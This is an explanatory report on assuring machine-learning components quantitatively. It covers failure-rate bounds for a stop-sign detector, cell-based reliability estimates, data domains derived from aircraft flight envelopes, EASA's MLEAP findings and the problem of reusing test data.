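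If the component is only used within its range and the test data are perfect, testing alone can support the claim. A component with a failure rate of exactly 0.2% would miss, on average, 200 of 100,000 images with stop signs. Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 149 misses to rule out a lucky result at such high confidence.

In practice, the car may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design of stop sign. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the range, so the researchers count every input from there as a failure. If t is the upper bound on the failure rate from the test and o is the share of inputs outside the range, then

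total ≤ t(1 − o) + o.

For example, if the component fails on at most 1% of inputs inside the range and 0.5% of inputs fall outside it, the total failure rate is at most 0.01 × 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.495%.

In the stop-sign example, o is 0.05%. Developers would estimate it from past vehicle locations, recorded images, the rate at which signs have changed, and expert judgement, because statistics alone are usually not enough. To keep the total at 0.2%, t may now be at most 0.15%, which allows only about 105 misses in 100,000 images. The share o also grows as streets and signs change. If it reached 0.2%, more testing could not help, because even a component that never failed inside its range would miss the target.

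Developers can recover some of this margin with a monitor that warns the rest of the system when an answer may be wrong. Let d be the lower bound on the share of failures that the monitor detects:

total ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o.

Kläs and colleagues assume that the monitor detects 85 of about 200 failures in the test, or 42.5%. At 99.99% confidence, this supports a detection rate of only about 30%, so they use that figure. The formula slightly overstates the monitor's benefit, because the monitor can reduce only the failures inside the range, but with these numbers the difference is less than one in a million.

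A second check can detect that the car has left the range. The researchers advise against giving a detection rate for most methods that look for unfamiliar images, because no representative collection of such images exists to test them on. A rate can be given for a check of the car's satellite position. If half of the out-of-range inputs come from driving abroad and the position check catches 99% of those, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-range inputs. If g is the share of all out-of-range inputs that the check catches, the last term becomes o(1 − g).

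The remaining problem is wrong labels. If an image shows a stop sign but the label doesn't, the test counts the component's miss as a correct answer. Images hard for people to label also tend to be hard for the component, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a failure, and add the share of wrong labels to the failure rate from the test. With 0.1% wrong labels and no other complications, the component must have fewer than 64 misses on the 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149.

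The table gives the highest value of t that still meets the target of 0.2%. Each row adds to the ones above it.

| What the developers take into account | Correct labels | 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 0.05% of inputs outside the range | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor that detects at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Position check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The last figure in the table is probably too generous. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster that summarises the method, use a stricter formula:

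total ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g) + e(1 − o),

where e is the share of wrong labels. Here the monitor gets no credit for failures hidden by wrong labels, and the limit falls from 0.15% to about 0.11%. This seems the sounder version, because the hidden failures were not among the 200 on which the developers measured the monitor.

The example also fails to meet its own target. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the 99.99% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.258%, which is above the highest limit in the table. Using this bound in the formula with the monitor and the position check gives a total of 0.206%, before accounting for label errors. A component that passes has to miss fewer signs, which leaves fewer failures for testing the monitor. Developers may therefore need a separate set of difficult images to test the monitor, and then have to show that it detects failures equally often in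 ordinary use.

The test bound and the monitor bound each hold with 99.99% confidence, so the guarantee for both together is 99.98%. The share of inputs outside the range has no such guarantee because it rests partly on expert judgement, so the total, however precise, is no more reliable than that estimate.

### Checking labels with the pyAC framework

Developers have to find label errors before they can put them into a formula. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) presents pyAC, a software framework that guides data scientists through this kind of evidence in the notebooks they already program in. pyAC came partly out of DAITA, a project on test data at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE.

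The framework starts from the familiar claims that the test data are unseen, representative and correctly labelled. Data scientists break these into smaller claims until they can support each one with a specific check, then follow a notebook that sets out the steps.

To find wrong labels, the team uses confident learning, which compares each label with a model's predictions and flags likely errors. People then check the flagged images and correct any wrong labels. The notebook stores the result with the versions of the data and the model, so that an outside assessor can repeat the check. The team later estimates how many errors remain, and that estimate can serve as e in the formula. Confident learning is less useful when labellers consistently made the same mistake, because a model trained on their labels will tend to agree with them.

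Three of the co-authors work for TRUMPF, a German machine-tool manufacturer, but the worked example uses traffic signs, and the paper gives no results from a TRUMPF machine or factory. Even for the traffic signs, the published notebook has dots in place of the numbers of suspected and confirmed label errors. TRUMPF's involvement is evidence of industrial interest, but there is no measured improvement in a test to report.

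### Dividing the input space into cells

The stop-sign calculation treats everything inside the intended range as one condition. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead apply the weighted sum to very small pieces of the input space, which they call cells. They do this to estimate the probability that a component will misclassify the next random input.

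A challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility illustrates the method. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the component must give it one of two labels, which could stand for a red and a green light.

1. Divide the square into cells. The researchers assume that points with different correct labels are always a certain distance apart, so that a small enough cell has only one correct label. The data suggested a distance of 0.004013. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

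2. Estimate the operational profile. They replace each recorded point with a smooth bump, add up the bumps, and take the height at the centre of a cell as a measure of how often inputs will fall there.

3. Measure robustness, meaning how reliably the component gives the correct label when an input changes slightly. They test random points in each cell and count the mistakes. Recorded points determine the correct label of the cell. If a cell contains points with different labels, the researchers count it as failing every time.

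4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results. They also combine the uncertainty of the two estimates into an upper bound on the total.

Most cells contain no recorded points. In these cells, Dong and colleagues treat the component's most frequent answer as the correct label. If the component makes the same mistake throughout such a cell, the mistake is counted as correct and the estimated failure rate is zero. They acknowledge that the rule fails in regions where the component performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label points there.

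Their results suggest that this matters. The next table compares ordinary test error with the cell-based estimates for three sets of points.

| Data | Ordinary test error | All cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, the profile raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49% because many inputs fall near the boundary between the two labels, where the component makes most of its mistakes. But the method assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If the test points also follow it, the ordinary test error directly estimates the same failure rate, and it is almost four times the method's estimate. The ratio is nearly ten for the sparse points and only one and a half for the dense points.

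Dong and colleagues say the estimates are low because components trained on such simple data are robust. The vote in empty cells is another likely cause, since the gap is largest where data are sparse. In the Siemens challenge, the bumps are also wide compared with the square, so they may shift some weight away from the crowded boundary.

The upper bounds do not account for any of this. For the Siemens challenge, Dong and colleagues give a 97.5% bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But they list a variance of 0.000004, and their formula then gives a bound of about 0.88%. The published bound is correct only if the figure in the variance column is the standard deviation. Either way, the bound covers only random error in the estimates, not errors from mislabelled cells.

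### Cells for photographs

A photograph of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours consists of 196,608 numbers, and dividing a space with that many dimensions would produce too many cells to examine. Dong and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, a type of network that compresses its input and that SMIRK used to detect anomalies, and estimate the operational profile from the compressed images. They then pick recorded images at random, make many slightly altered versions of each, and measure how often the component gets these versions wrong.

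The outcome can reverse a comparison between two components. The researchers trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one normally and gave the other adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the component so that it learns to resist such changes.

| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Cell-based failure estimate |
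|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The first classifier does better in ordinary testing, but the cell-based method gives the second a lower estimated failure rate. Which one would fail less in use depends on how real images vary. Dong and colleagues assume that all small pixel changes within a cell are equally likely, but they note that natural variations, such as changes in lighting, may follow a different pattern. If images from the camera in use rarely contain the changes that cause the first classifier to fail, the 31.5% estimate greatly overstates its failure rate.

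The weighting also counts frequency twice if the recorded images follow the profile, as the method assumes. Suppose that 90 of 100 recorded images show clear water and ten show murky water, and that the two kinds take up equal room in the compressed space. A random selection already contains about nine clear images for each murky one. The formula then gives each clear image nine times the weight of a murky one, because clear water is more common in the profile. Murky water therefore gets 1/82 of the total weight, or about 1.2%, instead of 10%.

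This could help explain why a handwritten-digit classifier that misread 2.35% of its test images received a cell-based failure estimate of 0.047%. Dong and colleagues warn that their way of selecting images for the calculation can introduce bias. They also applied the method to a hospital tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, and the estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. However, the tool has only 11 inputs, so the agreement supports the calculation for small problems more than its extension to photographs.

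### The underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues applied the image version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The vehicle follows a planned route, recognises objects, keeps a safe distance from them and returns to a docking cage. The simulation reproduces a wave tank in their laboratory. They collected the training images in a larger simulated pool so that the component would not just learn what the tank looks like.

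The researchers first worked out how a misclassification could cause harm. If the component mistakes one object for another, the vehicle may plan a bad path, come too close to the equipment and hit it. One can use a fault tree to derive a limit for the component from a limit on such collisions, but the researchers could not arrive at a number. They suggest that the vehicle should perform at least as well as human divers or remote operators, but hardly any data exist on how often those fail.

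The component was a YOLOv3 network, a widely used object detector. The next table shows its average precision for each object on the test images. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when the detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Object | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.971 | 0.914 |
| Floating ball | 0.909 | 0.883 |
| Gas canister | 0.874 | 0.843 |
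| Gas tank | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| Oil barrel | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Mean | 0.917 | 0.854 |

Average precision fell for every object after adversarial training, most of all for the docking cage. But the cell-based method gave the adversarially trained version a lower failure rate, because that version was more robust to small changes in the images. The researchers plot this rate without giving its value, so readers cannot compare it with a numerical limit. Weighting by the profile made little difference because the profile was fairly even.

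The study shows that a team can carry out the steps for a realistic detector, but it does not establish how often the vehicle would fail at sea, because the profile describes missions in a simulated tank with six objects. A team would need separate data for murky water, marine growth on a pipe and unfamiliar debris.

The team also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training did more damage here, lowering mean average precision from 0.988 to 0.801 overall and from 0.990 to 0.520 for the one-way sign. Robustness around an image is of little value if the component gets the original image wrong. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can make the component less reliable overall, even though it resists small changes better.

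### When nobody knows the true profile

All these totals depend on estimated weights. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) treats estimating such weights as the main difficulty in measuring failure rates. He defines a component as acceptably safe if the inputs on which it meets its guarantees make up a large enough share of all the inputs it will receive under the assumed conditions. Calculating that share requires the probability of every input, and Burton writes that for systems such as self-driving cars, this distribution "can never be perfectly characterized".

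Developers instead count the failures in a sample and divide by the number of inputs, which treats each input as equally likely. Burton regards the result as a proxy for the real failure rate. In the stop-sign table, if the commuter saw 10% of signs at night instead of 5%, and 75% on clear days, the total would rise from 0.255% to 0.35%. A larger test with the wrong mix of conditions would only estimate the wrong total more precisely, and any condition nobody had listed would be left out of the total.

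*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) bases a component's performance requirements on the same distribution of inputs, so a mistake in that distribution can distort both the limit and the test of whether the component meets it.

Developers can respond by choosing cautious weights. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which deals with groups of language models, replaces the single estimate of each condition's share of inputs with a range that narrows as the record of actual use grows. In the method's standard form, a condition that occurs m times in a log of M inputs has a share between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where a larger s makes the estimate more cautious. If the commuter's log contains 100 stop signs, five of them at night, and s is 2, the share at night is between 4.9% and 6.9%. Night is the worst condition, and giving it all the extra weight raises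 the total failure rate from 0.255% to 0.29%.

This protects against the error a short log can cause, but not against a change in how people use the car. If the owner starts working nights, the old log no longer applies, however long it is.

The most cautious choice is to use the highest failure rate among the conditions, which requires no profile. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so the stop-sign component misses at most 2% of signs under any mix of the three conditions. Developers who need a limit of 0.5% for every possible user therefore have to achieve 0.5% in each condition. The component exceeds this limit at night, so they have to improve it or exclude night driving from the scope of assurance. Burton expects that many applications will need a restriction of this kind for a convincing argument to be possible. The 2% limit covers only the listed conditions and assumes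 that the images tested in each one were typical of it.

Developers can also take a middle course between these two choices by making the profile part of the claim. For example, they can claim that the component misses at most 0.3% of stop signs as long as no more than 7% of the signs are at night and no more than 15% are in rain by day. The vehicle can check these proportions during operation with a clock and a rain sensor, by counting the signs it detects and correcting for the ones it misses.

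Monitoring the profile is easier than monitoring failures because nobody has to label the images. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating it continuously from the inputs and watching for sudden changes. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* measures a change by adding up the absolute differences between the old and new shares and halving the result. In its example, shares of 60%, 20%, 5% and 15% become 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, a change of 0.20. Moving the stop-sign component from the commuter's car to the delivery vehicle would be a change of 0.60. If the new shares include a condition without any tests, reweighting cannot help, and the team has to review the evidence and the operating range.

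Developers can also update the failure rates. *CUBICS* (2026) divides the operating range into situations and gives each component a separate guarantee for each situation. It updates the estimates with evidence from operation and combines them into an overall guarantee. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the operating range itself from recorded data and allows updates as new data arrive.

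Such updates require knowing which of the component's answers were wrong. A missed stop sign leaves no detection in the log, so the developers need a map, another sensor or a person watching the recording to find it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar problem with a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and the answer depends on their model of the car and the other drivers.

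The level of detail in failure records also matters. Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of a log with 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only four failures, without their type. Salako and Muhammad show mathematically that the coarser data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them conservatively. Their calculation still assumes a stable profile within a fixed set of conditions, so Burton's objection applies even with more detailed failure records.

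Salako and Muhammad also describe earlier work on staged deployment, in which a company limits the early use of its vehicles and relies on their safe operation to justify the next stage. For the stop-sign component, the developers might begin with commuters on clear days and keep a driver responsible for stopping. This limits the harm while there is little evidence, and lets the developers replace some of the guesses in the profile with data from real trips. But a thousand safe trips on summer mornings provide almost no evidence about deliveries on winter nights, so the developers would have to test the component again for that stage.

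## Defining the data range for an aircraft from its flight envelope

Developers of road vehicles have to decide for themselves where a condition such as "night" begins and which combinations of conditions can occur. For aircraft, the flight envelope already defines much of this. It is the set of combinations of speed, altitude and sometimes other variables in which an aircraft may fly. If the aircraft flies too slowly, it can't produce enough lift, and if it flies too fast, the air can overload its structure. Both speed limits change with altitude, so the envelope can be drawn as a region on a chart of speed against altitude.

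*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023 conference paper) shows how engineers can derive the data range for a learned component from the shape of the flight envelope. Its example uses two variables, altitude and Mach number (the aircraft's true airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The envelope and its data points are invented, and the researchers do not report training a component on them.

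### From the aircraft to the model

The engineers first describe the conditions under which the whole aircraft must fulfil its missions. Kaakai and colleagues group the variables that describe these conditions into three kinds. Environmental variables include temperature, wind and, for cameras, brightness and blur. Operational variables include altitude, Mach number and pitch. System health variables cover whether the system must keep working with, for example, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Flights by healthy aircraft provide no data on such failures or damage.

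The engineers then assign part of this domain to each level of the design. In the example, the component works only during takeoff, so they assign it only the bottom of the envelope, up to Mach 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The component consists of a trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. There are too few recorded takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the engineers restrict the model to altitudes at sea level and above.

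The component's domain stays the same. When an aircraft takes off from an airfield at −1,000 feet, the component still has to accept the input, withhold it from the model and hand the task to another function.

| Domain | Mach number | Altitude | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole aircraft | Full envelope | Full envelope | Missions and safe flight |
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Takeoff only |
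| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | Too few data below sea level |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Heavy cargo aircraft take off faster |

The last row shows what happens if the specification was wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The engineers can exclude them from the design, or they can accept that they missed a requirement and extend the range. Extending the range changes what the component has to handle, but the model still has not been trained on takeoffs between Mach 0.4 and 0.5.

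The region that the data fill is also distinct from the model's domain. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish the data used to develop the model from other inputs it will receive inside its domain, and expect the model to generalise from the first to the second. They do not say how many takeoffs below sea level would have been enough, and they leave to a later paper a method for checking how well data cover the rest of the domain. A team could therefore define the model's domain correctly and still have no recorded flights in large parts of it.

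### Why a minimum and a maximum are not enough

Separate limits for Mach number and altitude describe a rectangle. The takeoff domain in the chart is a pentagon that leaves out one corner of this rectangle. At that corner, the aircraft would be standing still at 15,000 feet, and no airport has a runway that high. A team that used only these limits would either report a gap in its data that nobody could fill or generate artificial data for takeoffs that cannot happen.

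Impossible combinations can take up much more of the range when there are more variables. Suppose the permitted combinations of two variables form an oval that touches all four sides of the rectangle set by their limits. The oval fills 79% of the rectangle. The equivalent shape fills only 16% of the range with five variables and 0.25% with ten. Real envelopes have other shapes, but a range set by separate limits can still include many impossible combinations when the variables constrain one another.

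Limits also hide empty regions between the data points. The following table shows an invented set of 1,000 recorded takeoffs.

| Airfield altitude | Below 0 °C | 0 to 20 °C | Above 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 ft | 120 | 410 | 260 |
| 2,500 to 5,000 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 to 7,500 ft | 95 | 115 | 0 |

Four of the nine cells are empty, but a summary of the lowest and highest values would show only that the data cover airfields from sea level to almost 7,500 feet and temperatures from frost to summer heat. Counting takeoffs by altitude would reveal the missing middle band, but not the lack of hot takeoffs from high airfields, because the data include 210 takeoffs from high airfields and 260 in hot weather. Hot, high-altitude takeoffs are among the most demanding because altitude and heat both thin the air, which reduces lift and engine thrust.

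Drawing a border around the outermost points would remove most of the hot, high corner but still enclose the empty band in the middle.

If the model passed a test on 1,000 new takeoffs with the same distribution, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, but the test would not directly measure its performance in the four empty cells. The team might use physics to justify including the middle band, because air density changes smoothly with altitude and the model has data on both sides. The hot, high corner has data on only two sides, so the model would have to extrapolate. Unless the team can collect or convincingly simulate such takeoffs, it should leave them out of the scope of assurance. The aircraft can enforce that restriction because it already measures altitude and temperature.

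### Takeoffs that do not fit the chart

Kaakai and colleagues classify each data point by its position in a domain. At an edge, exactly one variable has its lowest or highest permitted value. At a corner, at least two do. (Their formal definition of a corner says "at least one", which would include every edge, but their examples use two.) The same takeoff can belong to different categories at different levels of the design:

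| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the component as specified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge | Interior |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outside | Corner |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | Impossible corner | Impossible corner |
| 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Outside | Outside |

A test plan therefore has to state whether it covers the model or the component. The model must behave correctly at the edges and corners of its data range, and the component must also recognise inputs that the model should never receive.

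Some errors move a data point from outside the takeoff domain to inside it, as when software wrongly scales an altitude of 20,000 feet to 2,000. A range check would accept the point, and the model would produce a control value for the wrong altitude. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the reading with one from an independent source.

A missing variable, such as temperature, is harder to detect. In the paper's example, the aircraft operates in warmer air than the training data came from. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number, and at 14,000 feet the model treats a takeoff at Mach 0.3 as one at Mach 0.225. This shift is unrealistically large. Heat alone would cause it only if the air were about 190 °C, and air 20 degrees warmer than standard would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.29. But the paper is right that two takeoffs at the same altitude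 and Mach number can require different responses if the temperature differs.

A monitor may not detect such a case. If the developers had known that temperature mattered and could measure it, they would have included it in the domain. Sometimes the model's output is so implausible that an output check catches the error. Otherwise, the main protection is a careful search for relevant variables before anyone collects data.

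Developers may discover misplaced points during testing, domain review, or aircraft service. Kaakai and colleagues expect them to then add variables or change the limits, which corresponds to the revision step in the loop of data definition and evaluation. Adding a variable can undo earlier work on coverage. In the table of 1,000 takeoffs, a team that considered only altitude would see that two of the three altitude bands were full. After adding temperature, it would have to fill nine cells, and it could do so only if someone had recorded the temperature of each past takeoff.

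The evidence for this approach is mainly expert agreement. The researchers developed it within an industry committee that is writing a standard, and they report that engineers are applying it to collision avoidance, safe flight termination and spacing aircraft as they approach an airport. They give no measurements showing that it leads to fewer gaps in the data or fewer failures.

### Rules for recording and sampling

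Developers can work out from the envelope which flights they need, but not how to record them. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, a 2021 proposal from a French workgroup, contains 44 recommendations on this and related questions. Its contributors came from the railway company SNCF, the aerospace companies Safran and Thales, and the car parts supplier Continental. Despite the title, it is not an official standard, and the workgroup labels it a work in progress.

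The following table applies some of its rules to the takeoff model. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Subject | Rule | Takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition chain | Use equipment as close as possible to the operational equipment, and estimate the effect of every difference | A test aircraft records speed 50 times a second and an airliner ten times, so the team reduces the test data to ten |
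| Variables | Name the variables that characterise the domain, and make the data traceable to it | Every record includes altitude, temperature, Mach number and aircraft weight |
| Proportions | Represent each situation sufficiently, but use operational proportions to evaluate operational performance | The team adds hot, high takeoffs to the training data but keeps their normal share in the test |
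| Changes over time | Make sure that the sensors in use remain identical to those used for data collection | A new type of airspeed sensor prompts a new check |

Reducing the rate works only if the test aircraft recorded more readings a second than the airliner. If the test aircraft had recorded ten a second and the airliner 50, the team could not have recovered the readings missing from the test data.

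The workgroup advises developers to remove outliers, which it defines as data irrelevant to operation, but Kaakai and colleagues want developers to analyse outliers first, because some may show that the domain is wrong. For example, a team that automatically deleted every takeoff above Mach 0.4 would lose its evidence about cargo aircraft.

The workgroup also gives a formula for the size of the test set. If a component makes errors on a share p̂ of n independent test samples, then with probability of at least 1 − δ its true error rate p satisfies

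p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

With ten errors in 1,000 takeoffs and 95% confidence, the formula gives a bound of 2.4%. An exact binomial calculation gives 1.7%, so the formula is conservative. With no errors, developers would need 600 tests to support a limit of 1%, compared with 299 under the zero-failure formula.

The workgroup states that the test set's size "shall satisfy" this relation, but the relation is true for any size. It becomes a requirement only when developers also decide how large the bound may be. Like the zero-failure formula, it assumes that the samples follow the target distribution.

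The workgroup acknowledges that it is hard to determine how much data a model needs and that representativeness requires more research. It expects developers to combine careful data collection with operating rules that restrict the domain and a way to prevent the model from being used outside that domain.

### What MLEAP found about measuring completeness

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a two-year project, known as MLEAP, to find practical methods for answering some of these questions. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their results in EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024). The findings are the consortium's and do not bind EASA.

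The consortium used three aviation tasks, which differ greatly in how easily anyone can define complete data.

| Task | Goal | Difficulty for the data |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' speech | At most 10% of words wrong | Noise, speaking speed and accents, including French and Chinese |
| Finding damage in images of aircraft | 95% accuracy in finding dents and lightning damage | High-dimensional images of varied surface damage |
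| ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones | Reproduce existing lookup tables completely | Uneven amounts of data for different outputs |

ACAS Xu is the easiest of these to check for completeness because its tables contain the correct answer for every listed combination of inputs, and no such tables exist for accents or dents.

The consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, and grouped them into technical requirements, development processes and other aspects of data quality. It then reviewed more than 80 references and selected methods to test, including commercial tools and academic methods that it had to reimplement. It first tried the methods on small practice data sets to see whether they worked as described. It then tried them on larger sets for similar tasks, to see whether they could handle a realistic amount of data,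 and finally on the aviation data.

The methods gave useful results for tables and images but not for speech, which the consortium tested using numerical representations of the recordings. Most of the methods had been designed for other purposes and did not measure completeness or representativeness directly. None could isolate even a few of the influencing factors, so a team could not tell from a poor score whether it had chosen the wrong variables or collected too few flights. The consortium concluded that no single tool is enough and that experts have to interpret the results. It still dismissed only a few methods and considered the results encouraging.

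It recommends starting from the design domain and the trained model's errors. Developers use the design domain to specify the data before collecting them, and later use the model's errors to find weaknesses in the data set. These errors cannot reveal problems where there are no data, such as at the combination of high temperature and high altitude in the invented takeoff data.

The consortium also examined generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. Some were precise enough to be useful for moderately sized networks, but the bounds were inconclusive for deep networks. They also depend on assumptions about data quality, so they cannot replace checking that the data are representative. Two attempts to reduce the effect of unbalanced data on the ACAS Xu model did not clearly improve its generalisation.

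Engineers can also sometimes cover gaps between test points by proving mathematically that the model's output stays within limits for every input in a small region. According to the consortium, such proofs usually work only locally, except for some models with few inputs. Engineers might be able to check the whole domain of the takeoff model, which has two or three inputs, but they could not expect to do the same for photographs of aircraft damage. Even a complete proof of stable behaviour would not show that the takeoff model's answer was correct if temperature was missing from its inputs.

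The targets also need interpretation. As with the pipe inspection records, a component could exceed 95% accuracy without finding any damage if few images showed any. A 10% word error rate counts a wrong altitude and a wrong greeting equally. The consortium also warns that common technical measures may not reflect what the complete system needs, and asks how the errors in the remaining 5% are distributed.

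### Where the aviation rules stand

As of October 2026, developers can consult detailed proposals from the European regulator and an unfinished industry standard. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists Issue 2 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, as guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation and to other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

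EASA followed its concept papers with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The agency wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act and wants the same framework to support further areas of aviation later. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for individual aviation domains. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving toward such requirements.

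EASA's conference paper suggests questions that authorities can already ask a developer, such as where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, how the developer selected the data and made them representative, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The paper gives no minimum number of flights or coverage threshold, so developers have to justify their own.

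The industry standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Kaakai and colleagues developed their flight-envelope approach for this standard. The public could comment on a draft from August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025).

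EUROCAE's web page for its WG-114 committee still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and a report on use cases are due on 30 June 2027. If the committee meets both dates, developers will have to work with the standard for six months without them.

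## Testing repeatedly on the same data: image recognition and an eye-screening trial

After a failed test of the aircraft's takeoff model, developers use the results to decide what to change before they test again. Each further test on the same data weakens the confidence bound, because the bound is valid only if nobody used that data to choose the component or the range.

### Twenty chances to pass by luck

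Suppose a team divides the takeoff range into twenty subranges by altitude and temperature. It accepts a subrange if the model passes 299 tests there without a failure, which by the zero-failure formula supports a failure rate limit of 1%. Suppose also that the model fails just over 1% of the time in every subrange, so the team should accept none of them.

Each subrange has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is

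1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If one subrange passes and the team drops the other nineteen, its report will contain 299 tests without a failure and a modest claim about a narrow range. The claim is false, but readers can't tell unless they know about the other nineteen.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of subranges, so each subrange is allowed a 0.25% chance of passing by luck instead of 5%. This raises the requirement to 597 clean tests per subrange, or 11,940 in total instead of 5,980. The requirement per subrange grows slowly, to 757 tests for 100 subranges and 986 for 1,000. The team has to count every subrange it tested, including those it later dropped.

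The stricter test also rejects more subranges that should pass. If the model's true failure rate were 0.1% in all twenty subranges, the team would accept about 15 of them with 299 tests each, but only about 11 with 597.

This correction works for a list that the team wrote before it saw any results. A team that uses the results to decide what to build next, and then tests on the same data, can get far more misleading results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random numbers in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated records with 10,000 attributes each and labeled every record at random with one of two labels, so no classifier could be expected to be right more than 50% of the time. They put 10,000 records in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout (test) set. Then they picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both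 sets and combined them into a classifier. Each correlation was slight and due to chance, but together they made the classifier appear more than 63% accurate on the holdout set.

### Two rebuilt image tests

Researchers in image recognition have compared their models on the same public test images for years, so their field is a good place to look for this kind of damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of the most popular collections: CIFAR-10, the small photographs that Dong and colleagues also used, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

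They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they showed each candidate image to at least ten online workers and recorded how many recognised the category in it. They then chose new images whose recognition rates matched those of the original images. This gave them 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They tested models from about a decade of research on these images.

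| Collection | Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | Older method (Fisher vectors) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, and chance could explain only about one point of the drop.

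Recht and colleagues thought that test-set reuse was an unlikely cause of the drop. Researchers had tuned the later models after many more years of results on the same images, so if reuse had inflated the scores, those models should have lost the most, but they kept their lead. Each point of improvement on the original images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The choice of images had a large effect. When the researchers used only the candidate ImageNet images that the most workers had recognised, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, instead of 11.8 points lower.

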